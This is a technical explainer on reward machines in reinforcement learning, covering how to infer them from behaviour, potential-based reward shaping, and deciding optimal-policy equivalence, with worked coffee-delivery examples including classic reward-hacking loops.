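with Φ = V under M minus V under N. So, in expectation, the rewards of M and N differ by potential-based shaping, with a potential that assigns a number to each triple. Skalse and colleagues describe shaping as widely known to preserve optimal policies, so M and N also have the same ordinary optimal policies. The converse is false, as the doubled machine shows. The definition by Shehab and colleagues therefore lies between attainable output equivalence and optimal-policy equivalence: it tolerates shaping, but not a change of scale.

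### Recovering a machine from behaviour

Shehab and colleagues used their definition to build an algorithm that takes a prefix tree policy, known up to some history length, and returns a minimal machine that fits it. If an agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes, so each such pair constrains the machine's arrows. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a set of logical constraints, looks for a one-node machine that meets all of these constraints, then a two-node machine, and so on. Once it has found the nodes and arrows, a separate step fills in rewards that make the observed policy optimal.

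Histories of length |S| · u_max² are always enough, where u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes of the true machine. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side and cuts out loops, as above. In practice, much shorter histories were enough. The table shows the bound for each task next to the length used.

| Task | Environment states | Node limit | Sufficient length | Length used | Machines that fit |
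|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | renamings only |
| Block stacking | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings |
| Block stacking with a trap | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | over 1,000 |

In the patrol task, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order, and its steps sometimes slip into a neighbouring cell. The researchers computed the regularised optimal policy for the true machine with λ = 1 and gave the algorithm only that policy, for histories of up to six labels. The solver then listed every machine consistent with this policy and found six, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. There are six because the start node is fixed and the other three can be ordered in 3 · 2 · 1 ways. Adding a hallway between the rooms required longer histories, because the shortest label sequence to the last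 node grew from A, B, C to A, hallway, B, hallway, C.

The solver determines only the nodes and arrows, so "the true machine" here means the true diagram. The policy determines the rewards on the arrows at most up to shaping.

When the labels are also unknown, there are more possible renamings. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* reports 36 solutions for the patrol task with histories of length 9, which come from six orders of the nodes times six namings of the labels. In a second task, a warehouse robot carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone. This task gave 12 solutions, which again differed only in names.

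At length 9, the patrol task produced about 414 million pairs of histories after which the agent acted differently, and storing them took nearly 25 gigabytes. The researchers therefore developed a method that checks only selected pairs. It starts with the candidate machines that fit short histories, then looks for pairs of longer histories that about half of the candidates send to the same node and the other half send to different nodes. If the agent acts differently after those two histories, the candidates that send both to the same node are eliminated. With this method, the researchers reached length 13 using 0.15 gigabytes of pairs. In 96.6% of 30 trials with the larger of two sample sizes, only the 36 correct solutions were left.

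The method stops when all remaining candidates are renamings of one machine. The paper notes that this may be stricter than necessary, since the method could stop as soon as all candidates are policy-equivalent, but it leaves a test for policy equivalence to future work.

### The trap that looks like success

In the stacking tasks, a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles. The plain version, with three target stacks to build in order, behaved like the patrol task. For the other version, Shehab and colleagues added a forbidden stack, d. The robot has to build stack a and then stack b without passing through d. If it succeeds, the machine moves to an end node that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through d, it gets an immediate reward of 0.2 and the machine moves to a trap node that gives 0 forever.

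The true machine has four nodes, but when the solver was limited to four nodes, it found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the policy. When limited to three, it found only one, up to renaming. In that smaller machine, a single node replaces both the rewarded end and the trap.

A policy only reflects differences between actions. The robot gets 1 per step at the rewarded end node and 0 per step at the trap node, whatever it does. No action is better than any other at either node, so the regularised policy chooses uniformly at random at both. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't tell whether the robot has finished its task or ruined it. The solver only has to separate histories after which the robot acts differently, so it doesn't have to keep the two nodes separate. Once three nodes are enough, a fourth can duplicate one of the others, with its arrows arranged in many different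 ways, which probably accounts for most of the 1,000 machines.

The smaller machine can still make the robot avoid d, because the rewards can move to the arrows that lead into the shared end node. With γ = 0.9, receiving 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A machine that gives 10 once, when the robot completes b, and 0 afterwards would therefore produce the same behaviour, as long as it still gives only 0.2 for d.

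The ordinary optimum would also merge the two nodes, because all actions tie at both of them. Policy equivalence preserves what the agent does, but not necessarily what the nodes mean to a person. Someone monitoring the robot could tell success from failure by looking at the current node of the four-node machine, but not of the three-node machine, even though the two are policy-equivalent.

The definition also assumes that the whole policy is known exactly. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, a later version of the work, also learns from recorded runs, including real data from mice in a labyrinth. The model did not fit the mice's behavior well. The norm of the difference between the policy induced by the learned machine and the measured policy was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chooses at random. For data like these, exact equality of policies is too strict,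 and any useful definition of equivalence would need a tolerance.

With simulated runs of 20 steps each, a million runs of the plain stacking task left only the two renamings of the true machine. For the task with the trap, a thousand runs left four candidates, and a million runs left the same four. In two of them, the forbidden stack had no effect on the machine. To rule those two out, the robot would have had to fall into the trap and then return to the first target stack, where its actions would show that it was no longer pursuing the task. But it rarely returns there, because it moves at random after falling into the trap.

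## Shaping over machine nodes: different rewards, same optimal policies

Machines A and B give different rewards, but for γ = 0.9 they have the same optimal policies in every environment that uses the three labels. This follows from a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide the agent before it finishes the task.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace shaping to Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple functions. Shaping can go wrong in reinforcement learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because it earned the reward again on each lap.

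Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent then earns a reward for driving towards the goal and loses it again if it drives away. According to the course notes, Porteus proved a similar result in 1975.

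For a reward machine, the potential can go on the nodes:

new output = old output + γΦ(next node) − Φ(current node).

The nodes and arrows stay the same, and so do the labels. Only the numbers on the arrows change.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Take any run, and write x₀ for the start node and xₜ for the node after step t. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

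The first bracket contributes γΦ(x₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(x₁). The second also contributes γ²Φ(x₂), which the third cancels, and so on. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

A machine has finitely many nodes, so Φ has a largest absolute value, and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Therefore

new return = old return − Φ(start node).

Every run begins at the start node, so no action can affect Φ(start node). Shaping therefore shifts the return of every run, and so the expected return of every policy, by the same amount, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This assumes that runs go on forever or end only at nodes with potential zero.

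The same argument works from every state. A run that starts at environment state s and node u shifts by −Φ(u), whatever the agent does first. Ng and colleagues work with the Bellman equation instead, and Klassen's slides reproduce their proof. Carried over to the product process, it subtracts Φ(u) from both sides of the equation for A's action values, then adds and subtracts γΦ(u′) on the right:

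q\*(s, u, a) − Φ(u) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) + γ · max( q\*(s′, u′, a′) − Φ(u′) ) ].

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped machine, and q\* − Φ is its solution. At any pair (s, u), shaping subtracts the same Φ(u) from the value of every action, so the same actions are optimal, including ties.

Klassen adds that the identity holds for the value of any policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the optimum under the shaped machine therefore falls 0.01 short under the original. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

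### From A to B

Machine B is A shaped with γ = 0.9 and the potentials Φ(u0) = 0, Φ(u1) = 0.5 and Φ(u2) = 0.

| Node and label | A pays | γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0, c | 0 | 0.9 · 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| u0, o or n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u1, c or n | 0 | 0.9 · 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.05 |
| u1, o | 1 | 0.9 · 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| u2, any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The start node has potential 0, so the returns under B should equal those under A, without even a constant difference. Here are the discounted payments under B in the two corridors of E1:

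| Payment | Corridor X | Corridor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 0.45 | step 1: 0.45000 | step 5: 0.29525 |
| Further steps at u1, −0.05 each | steps 2 to 9: −0.25629 | steps 6 to 10: −0.12091 |
| Delivery, 0.5 | step 10: 0.19371 | step 11: 0.17434 |
| Return under B | 0.38742 | 0.34868 |
| Return under A | 0.9⁹ = 0.38742 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.34868 |

Under B, corridor Y had a higher undiscounted total than X, but X had the higher discounted return, by the same margin as under A.

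The 0.45 for the coffee works like an advance on the delivery reward. In X, the penalties of 0.05 take back 0.256 of it, and the smaller reward on delivery takes back the remaining 0.194. An agent that picks up coffee at the first step and never delivers it gets a penalty of 0.05 at every later step. The discounted penalties add up to 0.05 · (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.45, so the agent's total discounted reward is zero, just as it would be under A.

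The −0.05 that the colleague deleted to make C was therefore a necessary part of the shaping, and no choice of potentials turns A into C. The loop at u0 gives a reward of 0 in both machines, so Φ(u0) must be 0. Since coffee gives 0.45, Φ(u1) must be 0.5, and each further step at u1 must then give −0.05. C omits these penalties, so the agent gets 0.256 more in X but only 0.121 more in Y. The theorem doesn't guarantee that C has the same optimal policies as A, although it may in a particular environment.

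Rewards written by language models tend to have this problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards leave out the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. It also warns that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which runs the agent prefers. The coffee bonus in C is a bonus of this kind.

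If the agent can earn a bonus more than once, the error can be much larger. Suppose the agent can spill the coffee, which sends the machine from u1 back to u0. Shaping gives that arrow a reward of 0.9 · 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so fetching a coffee and spilling it at the next step earns 0.45 − 0.9 · 0.5 = 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no cycle becomes profitable relative to the original objective, although single steps around it may carry positive rewards. If the engineer left the reward for spilling at 0, an agent that could refill at once would earn 0.45 at every other step, for a discounted total of 0.45/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37. The fastest possible delivery is worth only 0.9 under B or C, so the agent would keep spilling coffee, as the bicycle kept circling.

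### A potential over histories

In an open office, the agent can cross the same stretch of floor with or without coffee. Under B, shaping adds 0 to the reward for a step there at u0 and −0.05 at u1. The same move in the environment therefore gets two different shaping rewards, and no potential over the environment's states alone could produce both. In terms of the environment, the potential is a function of the label history, with each label sequence getting the potential of the node it leads to.

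The 1999 theorem is about potentials over states. It applies here because a potential over nodes is a potential over the product process's states, the pairs (s, u), that ignores s. The cancellation argument also works without the product process, whenever each step begins with the potential with which the previous step ended, so any bounded potential over histories would do. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) lists related extensions by other researchers, including potentials that depend on the time step.

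A reward machine can only output shaping rewards that its nodes can track. A potential that depended on the agent's distance from the coffee counter would also preserve the optimal policies, but the machine couldn't compute it because it receives only labels. Extra nodes allow more shaping rewards. In the copy of A with the doubled node, the engineer could set Φ(u1a) = 0.5 and Φ(u1b) = 0.3. Each step from u1a to u1b would then give a reward of −0.23, and each step from u1b to u1a would give 0.15. This alternation serves no purpose, and no potential on A's three nodes produces it, but the machine still has the same optimal policies as A.

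Ng and colleagues already used a potential of roughly this kind. In one of their test environments, which Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The researchers enlarged the state to record the flags collected so far, as the nodes of a reward machine do. With n flags collected, the potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 · t, where t estimates the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. The factor in front of t rises from −0.9 with no flags to −0.1 with all four.

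The cancellation does not depend on the environment's transition probabilities, its number of states or the layout of the building, so the engineer can shape A before knowing which office the agent will work in. A and B have the same optimal policies in E1, in E2, in an open office and in a building where corridors randomly close, as long as γ is 0.9. B's rewards are calculated using that value, so a different discount factor would need a different B.

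### Scaling

Multiplying every output by the same positive number k, as in the doubled version of A, also preserves the optimal policies because it multiplies every return by k. Ng and colleagues call this the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory. The factor must be positive because k = 0 gives the all-zero machine and k = −1 turns A into −A.

Scaling and shaping can be combined. Doubling B's rewards produces a machine that gives a reward of 0.9 for coffee, −0.1 for each further step at u1 and 1 for delivery. Doubling A's rewards and then shaping with Φ(u1) = 1 produces the same machine. Its returns are 0.775 in X and 0.697 in Y, twice those of A.

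Adding the same constant to every output is a case of shaping, with equal potentials on all nodes. If every node has potential −1, the extra reward at each step is −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. The return of every run then rises by 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. This again assumes that runs never end.

Ng and colleagues also claim a converse, that any other change may lead to suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the environment.

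### Computing potentials from the machine

The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Klassen's slides describe the optimal value of each state as an ideal choice, because the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. However, finding those values amounts to solving the original task.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute a rough substitute from the machine alone. They treat the machine itself as a Markov decision process, in which the nodes are the states and the labels are the actions. It is as if the agent could make any event happen whenever it liked. They then apply value iteration, which starts with v(u) = 0 for every node and repeatedly sets

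v(u) = max over labels ℓ of [ δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γ · v(next node) ]

until nothing changes.

For machine A with γ = 0.9, the first pass through u0, u1 and u2 sets v(u1) = 1, the reward for delivery. The second pass sets v(u0) = 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, because coffee leads to u1 one step later. The third pass changes nothing, and v(u2) remains 0. These values are far too high for the corridors, where the best return from the entrance of E1 is 0.387, because they are calculated as if the agent gets its coffee at the first step and reaches the office at the second.

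Toro Icarte and colleagues then set Φ = −v, with a minus sign, whereas Klassen's suggestion amounts to Φ = v. Applied to A, the two choices give these machines:

| Node and label | Output with Φ = −v | Output with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|
| u0, c | 0 | 0 |
| u0, o or n | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| u1, c or n | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| u1, o | 2 | 0 |
| u2, any | 0 | 0 |

With the minus sign, the returns are 1.287 in X and 1.249 in Y, each 0.9 higher than under A. With the plus sign, they are −0.513 and −0.551, each 0.9 lower than under A. X leads by 0.039 in both cases, as it does under A. The theorem holds with either sign, because −Φ is a potential whenever Φ is.

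The sign does change the rewards the agent receives along the way. Toro Icarte and colleagues chose the minus sign to encourage progress, pointing out that the agent gets 0.1 for waiting with coffee but only 0.09 for waiting without it. This incentive is weak, however, and the agent gets 0 on the step when it picks up the coffee, which is less than it would get by waiting. With the plus sign, the reward for waiting is always negative and the reward for picking up the coffee is 0, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would pick it up.

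The paper's example includes fragile decorations, and breaking one ends the errand. The shaped machine rewards the agent for this with 0.9 before it has coffee (at u0) and 1.0 after (at u1). This gives the agent no reason to break a decoration rather than do nothing, because waiting forever earns the same amount, 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 at u0 and 1 at u1. The two options are also equal in the original machine, where both earn 0.

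Poor estimates do not change the optimal policies either. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct. A bad potential can still make training harder, and *RECREG* (2026) reports that automated shaping slightly destabilised learning in one of its tests.

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, computed potentials in the same way for their baseline, but objected that the resulting rewards are not interpretable. They proposed a bonus r for every step that brings the agent closer to a target, and a reward R for reaching it. In their worst case, two targets lie in opposite corners of a grid, so every move brings the agent closer to one and earns the bonus. An agent that walks back and forth forever collects r/(1 − γ). The shortest path is guaranteed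 to remain optimal only if this is less than R, that is, if r < R(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bonus has to stay below 0.1. Their rewards are easier to interpret than shaped ones, but someone has to check their size, whereas a potential of any size preserves the optimal policies.

### When the agent isn't sure of the node

So far the agent has always known the machine's current node. A real agent detects events with sensors or learned models, which make mistakes, so it may not know whether it has the coffee. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* therefore gives the agent a belief, which is a probability for each node, and updates it after every step. The potential of a belief b is the expected potential of the node:

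Φ(b) = Σ b(u) · Φ(u).

The shaping reward is γΦ(next belief) − Φ(current belief), as before.

In one of the paper's examples, the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells in the office grid have coffee. So when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent has found it is only about 65%. With the potentials of machine B, the agent would get a shaping reward of about 0.9 · 0.65 · 0.5 ≈ 0.29 at that step instead of 0.45. If later readings raised the probability, the agent would get more of the shaping reward.

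The paper states that potential-based shaping in general preserves the optimal policies. For beliefs, it claims only that the shaping reward has the same potential-based form and is analogous to an earlier method for environments that the agent can only partly observe. The cancellation argument still applies, because a belief is computed from the history and each step starts with the belief that the previous step ended with. Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies for the expected rewards that the agent computes from its beliefs. If the sensor model is wrong, these policies may not be optimal for the actual errand.

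The argument also needs finite potentials, which the paper's definition doesn't always provide. It sets a node's potential to the number of nodes minus the length of the shortest path to success, and treats the path as infinitely long where success can't be reached. The failure node therefore has a potential of minus infinity, which the researchers replace with a large finite number in practice. If that number were −1,000, a rise of one percentage point in the probability of failure would lower the potential of the belief by about 10, ten times the reward for completing the task. In the paper's coffee example, the success node has a potential of 4, so the last term of the sum, γᵀΦ(x_T), doesn't vanish if the episode ends there.

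## Deciding policy equivalence in one known environment

No choice of potentials turns A into C, but the two machines can still have the same optimal policies in a particular environment. These are their returns from the entrance for γ = 0.9:

| Corridor | Under A | Under C |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.387 | 0.644 |
| Y | 0.349 | 0.470 |
| Z | 0.430 | 0.510 |

In E1, the choice is between X and Y, and X is better under both A and C, so the two machines are optimal-policy equivalent there. In E2, the choice is between X and Z. Z is better under A but X is better under C, so the machines are not optimal-policy equivalent in E2.

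The difference comes from the coffee bonus. It is worth 0.45 in X but only 0.295 in Z, where the agent gets it four steps later. Under C, the earlier delivery in Z makes up only 0.022 of that shortfall. The same bias towards early coffee does no harm in E1, because the corridor with the early coffee is also the quicker way to the office.

### Solving the joint product

For a known environment with finitely many states, the following procedure decides whether machines M and N are optimal-policy equivalent:

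1. Starting from the initial state and the two start nodes, collect every joint state (s, u, v) that some run can reach. This is the same search as for attainable output equivalence, without the comparison of rewards.
2. Compute the optimal action values under M's rewards.
3. Do the same under N's rewards.
4. At each collected joint state, compare the set of best actions under M with the set under N. The machines are equivalent if the two sets are equal everywhere.

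In the patrol task by Shehab and colleagues, the environment has 16 states and the machine has four nodes. Comparing this machine with another four-node machine involves at most 16 · 4 · 4 = 256 joint states. Steps 2 and 3 involve fewer, because N's node doesn't affect M's action values. It is enough to solve each machine's own product process, which has at most 64 state-node pairs, and look up the values in step 4. A large set of possible labels doesn't slow the procedure down, since each transition of the environment has only one label.

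Linear programming is one way to do steps 2 and 3. It looks for the smallest numbers V(x), one per state x of the process, that satisfy

V(x) ≥ Σ p(x′ | x, a) · [ r(x, a, x′) + γV(x′) ] for every state x and action a.

The solution is the optimal value function, and an action is optimal in a state exactly when its inequality there holds with equality. Policy iteration also finds this function. It starts with any policy, computes its values by solving a system of linear equations, switches each state to the action that is best given those values, and repeats until no switch improves the policy.

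Both methods are efficient when γ is fixed. Mansour and Singh (2013), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, describe linear programming as polynomial in the size of the problem's description and the discount factor. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed γ, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. The whole procedure therefore takes polynomial time for a fixed rational γ and rational rewards and probabilities.

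The guarantee is weaker if γ is part of the input. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) shows that policy iteration's running time is then polynomial in the denominator of γ, which can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it. The 2026 paper proves that the usual version of policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds, even in environments without randomness. In those environments, a version called Dantzig's rule, which changes the policy in one state at a time, where the apparent gain is largest, is strongly polynomial for every discount factor. The corridors have no randomness and γ = 0.9, so either version would work.

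Value iteration is simpler to program but less suited to an exact comparison. With γ = 0.9, each round reduces the worst-case error by a tenth, so each additional correct decimal place takes about 22 more rounds. Telling apart two actions whose values differ only in the thirtieth decimal place could take several hundred rounds. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) shows that this dependence on the size of the numbers is unavoidable for the method.

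Step 4 checks whether two action values are exactly equal, so the procedure needs exact arithmetic. If γ, the rewards and the probabilities are fractions, the action values are fractions too, because they solve linear equations with fractional coefficients. Under A, for example, the value of entering X is 387,420,489/1,000,000,000. Ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent 0.9 exactly, because it has no finite binary expansion. Rounding can therefore give two tied actions slightly different values, and the program would then report a difference that doesn't exist.

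### A certificate that others can check

Skalse and colleagues give an exact description of all the reward functions that share their optimal policies in one environment. Take two reward functions R₁ and R₂ on the same Markov decision process. By Theorem 3.2 of their paper, R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies if and only if there is a function Ψ on the states such that, for every state x and action a,

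Σ p(x′ | x, a) · [ R₂(x, a, x′) + γΨ(x′) ] ≤ Ψ(x),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁.

If the condition holds, the inequality holds with equality for at least one action in every state, because every state has an action that is optimal under R₁. Ψ(x) is therefore the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. The actions that give equality are then the optimal actions under R₂, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if the two reward functions have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ meets the condition.

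For two reward machines, the process is the joint product and the states x are triples. Anyone who has solved it can give a third party a certificate that lists joint states with their optimal values under M and under N. The third party can check the certificate without solving anything or trusting the program that did. They first check that the list contains the starting triple and every triple reachable in one move from a listed one. For each machine, they then check that every action satisfies the inequality and that at least one action in each joint state makes it tight. Finally, they compare the tight actions under the two machines. This takes one weighted sum per machine for every joint state and action, or at most 2 · 256 · 4 = 2,048 sums for the patrol task, where the robot has four actions.

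In E1, machines A and C are always at the same node as each other, because they share their arrows, so only 22 joint states are reachable. These are the values at the three that matter for the agent's decision:

| Joint state | Value under A | Value under C |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 0.38742 | 0.64371 |
| First position in X | 0.43047 | 0.21523 |
| First position in Y | 0.38742 | 0.52176 |

The checks at the entrance are:

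| Machine and action | Reward + 0.9 · next value | Value at the entrance | Tight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, enter X | 0 + 0.9 · 0.43047 = 0.38742 | 0.38742 | yes |
| A, enter Y | 0 + 0.9 · 0.38742 = 0.34868 | 0.38742 | no |
| C, enter X | 0.45 + 0.9 · 0.21523 = 0.64371 | 0.64371 | yes |
| C, enter Y | 0 + 0.9 · 0.52176 = 0.46958 | 0.64371 | no |

The table rounds to five decimals, but a real certificate would list exact fractions. Under each machine, only entering X is tight. At the other 21 joint states the agent has a single move, which must be tight under both machines. For example, one step before the office in X, C's value is 0.5, which equals the reward of 0.5 for the delivery plus 0.9 times the value of 0 afterwards.

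No certificate exists in E2 because the conditions on Ψ at the entrance contradict each other. At the far end of each corridor, the agent stays put and gets no reward, so Ψ = 0.9Ψ and Ψ is zero. Working backwards from these zeros determines Ψ at every position in the corridors, including 0.56720 at the first position in Z. At the entrance, the inequality for X requires Ψ to be at least 0.64371. But A's best action there is to enter Z, so the inequality for Z must hold with equality, which requires Ψ to be 0.9 · 0.56720 = 0.51048.

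### What one environment lets through

The theorem can also be used to rewrite rewards without changing the optimal policies. One can pick any Ψ, set the expected reward of each optimal action to Ψ(x) minus γ times the expected Ψ at the next state, and give every other action less than that. With Ψ = 0 everywhere, optimal actions get 0 and all others get a penalty. In E1, a two-node machine can do this by giving −1 if the first label is n and 0 if it is c, then moving to its second node and giving 0 forever. This machine makes the agent enter X, as A does, but its rewards don't depend on the office. It is optimal-policy equivalent to A in E1 only because someone has already worked out the optimal policy and written it into the rewards.

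Potential-based shaping doesn't allow rewrites like this. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that, in a fixed environment, adding a reward function F to a reward function R preserves the optimal policies for every R exactly when every policy is optimal under F alone. The difference between C and A fails this test in E1, because it is worth 0.256 in X but 0.121 in Y. Adding it to A doesn't change the optimal policies because A already favours X. If A had favoured Y by less than 0.135, the same addition would have reversed the choice.

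As with attainable output equivalence, rewards that the agent can never receive don't matter. In E1 only five of the nine combinations of node and label occur, so the rewards for the other four could be anything.

If an action can have several outcomes, raising the reward for one and lowering it for another also leaves the action's value unchanged, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, because S′ is their symbol for the next state. Their definition includes changes to the rewards for impossible transitions, since these don't affect the expectation.

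For example, suppose the agent first chooses between two coffee counters, then stays at the one it chose until it gets a coffee. Each attempt succeeds half the time and is labelled c if it succeeds and n if it fails. If A instead gives 0.3 for c and −0.3 for n at u0, the expected reward of an attempt is still 0, so every action value stays the same.

Now put a better coffee machine at one counter, so that attempts there succeed nine times in ten. The expected bonus per attempt at that counter becomes 0.9 · 0.3 − 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.24. Suppose the reliable counter is three steps from the office and the unreliable one is a single step away:

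| Counter | Return under A | Return under the changed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, one step from the office | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Reliable, three steps from the office | 0.721 | 0.985 |

The changed machine now leads the agent to the wrong counter. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result, that any reward function can be redistributed in a way that is harmless under one set of transition probabilities but produces any chosen expected rewards under another, at every state and action where the probabilities differ. A reward machine allows fewer such changes because it uses the same arrow in many places, but the example needs only two arrows.

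Much of this freedom disappears for entropy-regularised policies. Skalse and colleagues show that only shaping and redistribution leave these policies unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this type of result to infinite state and action spaces, where changing rewards on events of probability zero also leaves the policies unchanged. A and C already have different entropy-regularised policies in E1. With λ = 0.1, the agent enters X with probability 59.6% under A and 85.1% under C.

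### Ties and rounding errors

When two choices tie, a small change to a reward can break exact equivalence. For example, corridors X and W both return 0.38742 under A and under B. Suppose someone stores B's penalty of −0.05 as −0.0499. The agent receives this penalty eight times in X but only four times in W, so the returns become 0.38793 in X and 0.38762 in W. Entering X is now the only optimal choice, so the rounded machine is no longer equivalent to A.

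This error is harmless if the goal is deliveries, since X is as good as W under A. An error of this size can break a tie, but it can't make a clearly worse action optimal. If every reward is off by at most ε, every optimal action value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε for γ = 0.9. An action whose value is more than 20ε below the best action's therefore remains worse. In E1, Y's value is 0.0387 below X's under A, so errors of up to 0.0019 in each reward can't make the agent choose Y.

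A more robust requirement is that every action optimal under the rewritten machine is also optimal under the original. The certificate must still show that each joint state has at least one tight action under the rewritten machine. It must now also show that all these tight actions are optimal under the original, but some of the original's optimal actions may no longer be tight. The rounded version of B passes this check in the environment with X and W. C passes it in E1 and fails it in E2.

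When rewards are learned from behaviour, Skalse and colleagues' theorem assumes that the observed agent uses all of its optimal actions. If it uses only some of them, the learned reward function may make the others suboptimal, but it won't make any action optimal that isn't optimal under the true reward.

### Bounding the loss

Even the one-sided check gives only a yes or no, and a rewritten machine that fails it might still produce nearly optimal behaviour. One can instead measure how much return, under the original machine, an agent would lose by following a policy that is optimal under the rewritten one. In E2, an agent trained on C enters X and gets 0.387 under A, where the best possible return is 0.430. The agent loses 0.043, or exactly 10%, because it delivers the coffee one step late.

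If the rewritten machine has several optimal policies, the loss depends on which one training finds. The worst case is the one with the lowest return under the original machine. To find it, we can remove every action that isn't optimal under the rewritten machine from the joint product. The result is another Markov decision process, which the same methods can solve by minimizing return instead of maximizing it.

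There is also a general bound that requires no solving. If the rewards of two machines never differ by more than ε at a step, then no policy's return differs by more than ε/(1 − γ) between them. A policy that is optimal for one therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the other. This bound is often too loose to be useful. C differs from B by at most 0.05 per step, so the bound on the loss is 2 · 0.05/0.1 = 1. The bound gives no information here, because B has the same returns as A from the start and no return under A can exceed 1.

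Comparing rewards directly can also mislead, because doubling every reward makes a machine look very different without changing the agent's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proposes a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that avoid this problem. These metrics first convert each reward function to a standard form, which removes differences due to shaping, redistribution or scale, and then measure how far apart the standard forms are.

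Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that is at least as good under the second reward function. Its loss under the first is at most a constant times the distance between the two reward functions, times the gap between the best and worst returns under the first. Skalse and Abate also prove a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, some such switch causes a large loss.

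The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. If p is the probability of entering X, the returns in the two environments are:

| Environment | Return under A | Return under C |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.349 + 0.039p | 0.470 + 0.174p |
| E2 | 0.430 − 0.043p | 0.510 + 0.133p |

In E1 both returns rise with p, so the distance between A and C is zero. In E2 one return falls as the other rises, so A and C rank the policies in opposite orders. Moving to a better policy under C can then lower the return under A by the entire gap between its best and worst values.

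Approximate answers are also easier to compute. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) shows that, for a fixed discount factor, reward size and tolerance, value iteration finds a nearly optimal policy in a strongly polynomial number of operations. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ = 0.9, then 88 rounds bring every value to within 0.001 of the optimum, no matter how many digits the rewards have.

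### When the environment can only be sampled

Often the transition probabilities are unknown, and the only way to learn about an environment is to run the agent in it. Each recorded run gives a return under both machines, since both can process the same labels afterwards. The action values are then estimates. Suppose that, with high confidence, all of them are within η of the true values. If, at every reachable joint state, the same action leads by more than 2η under both machines, then the machines are equivalent, with the same confidence. If, at some joint state, one action leads by more than 2η under M and a different one does under N, they are not equivalent. When the gap is smaller, the result is inconclusive. More runs reduce η but never to zero, so sampling alone can't confirm an exact tie.

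Small gaps in average return take many runs to detect when the environment is random. Nothing in E1 is random, so one run through each corridor is enough. If the corridors had random delays and the average returns under A were still 0.387 and 0.349, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average can be from its expected value) would require about 5,840 runs through each corridor to tell them apart with 95% confidence.

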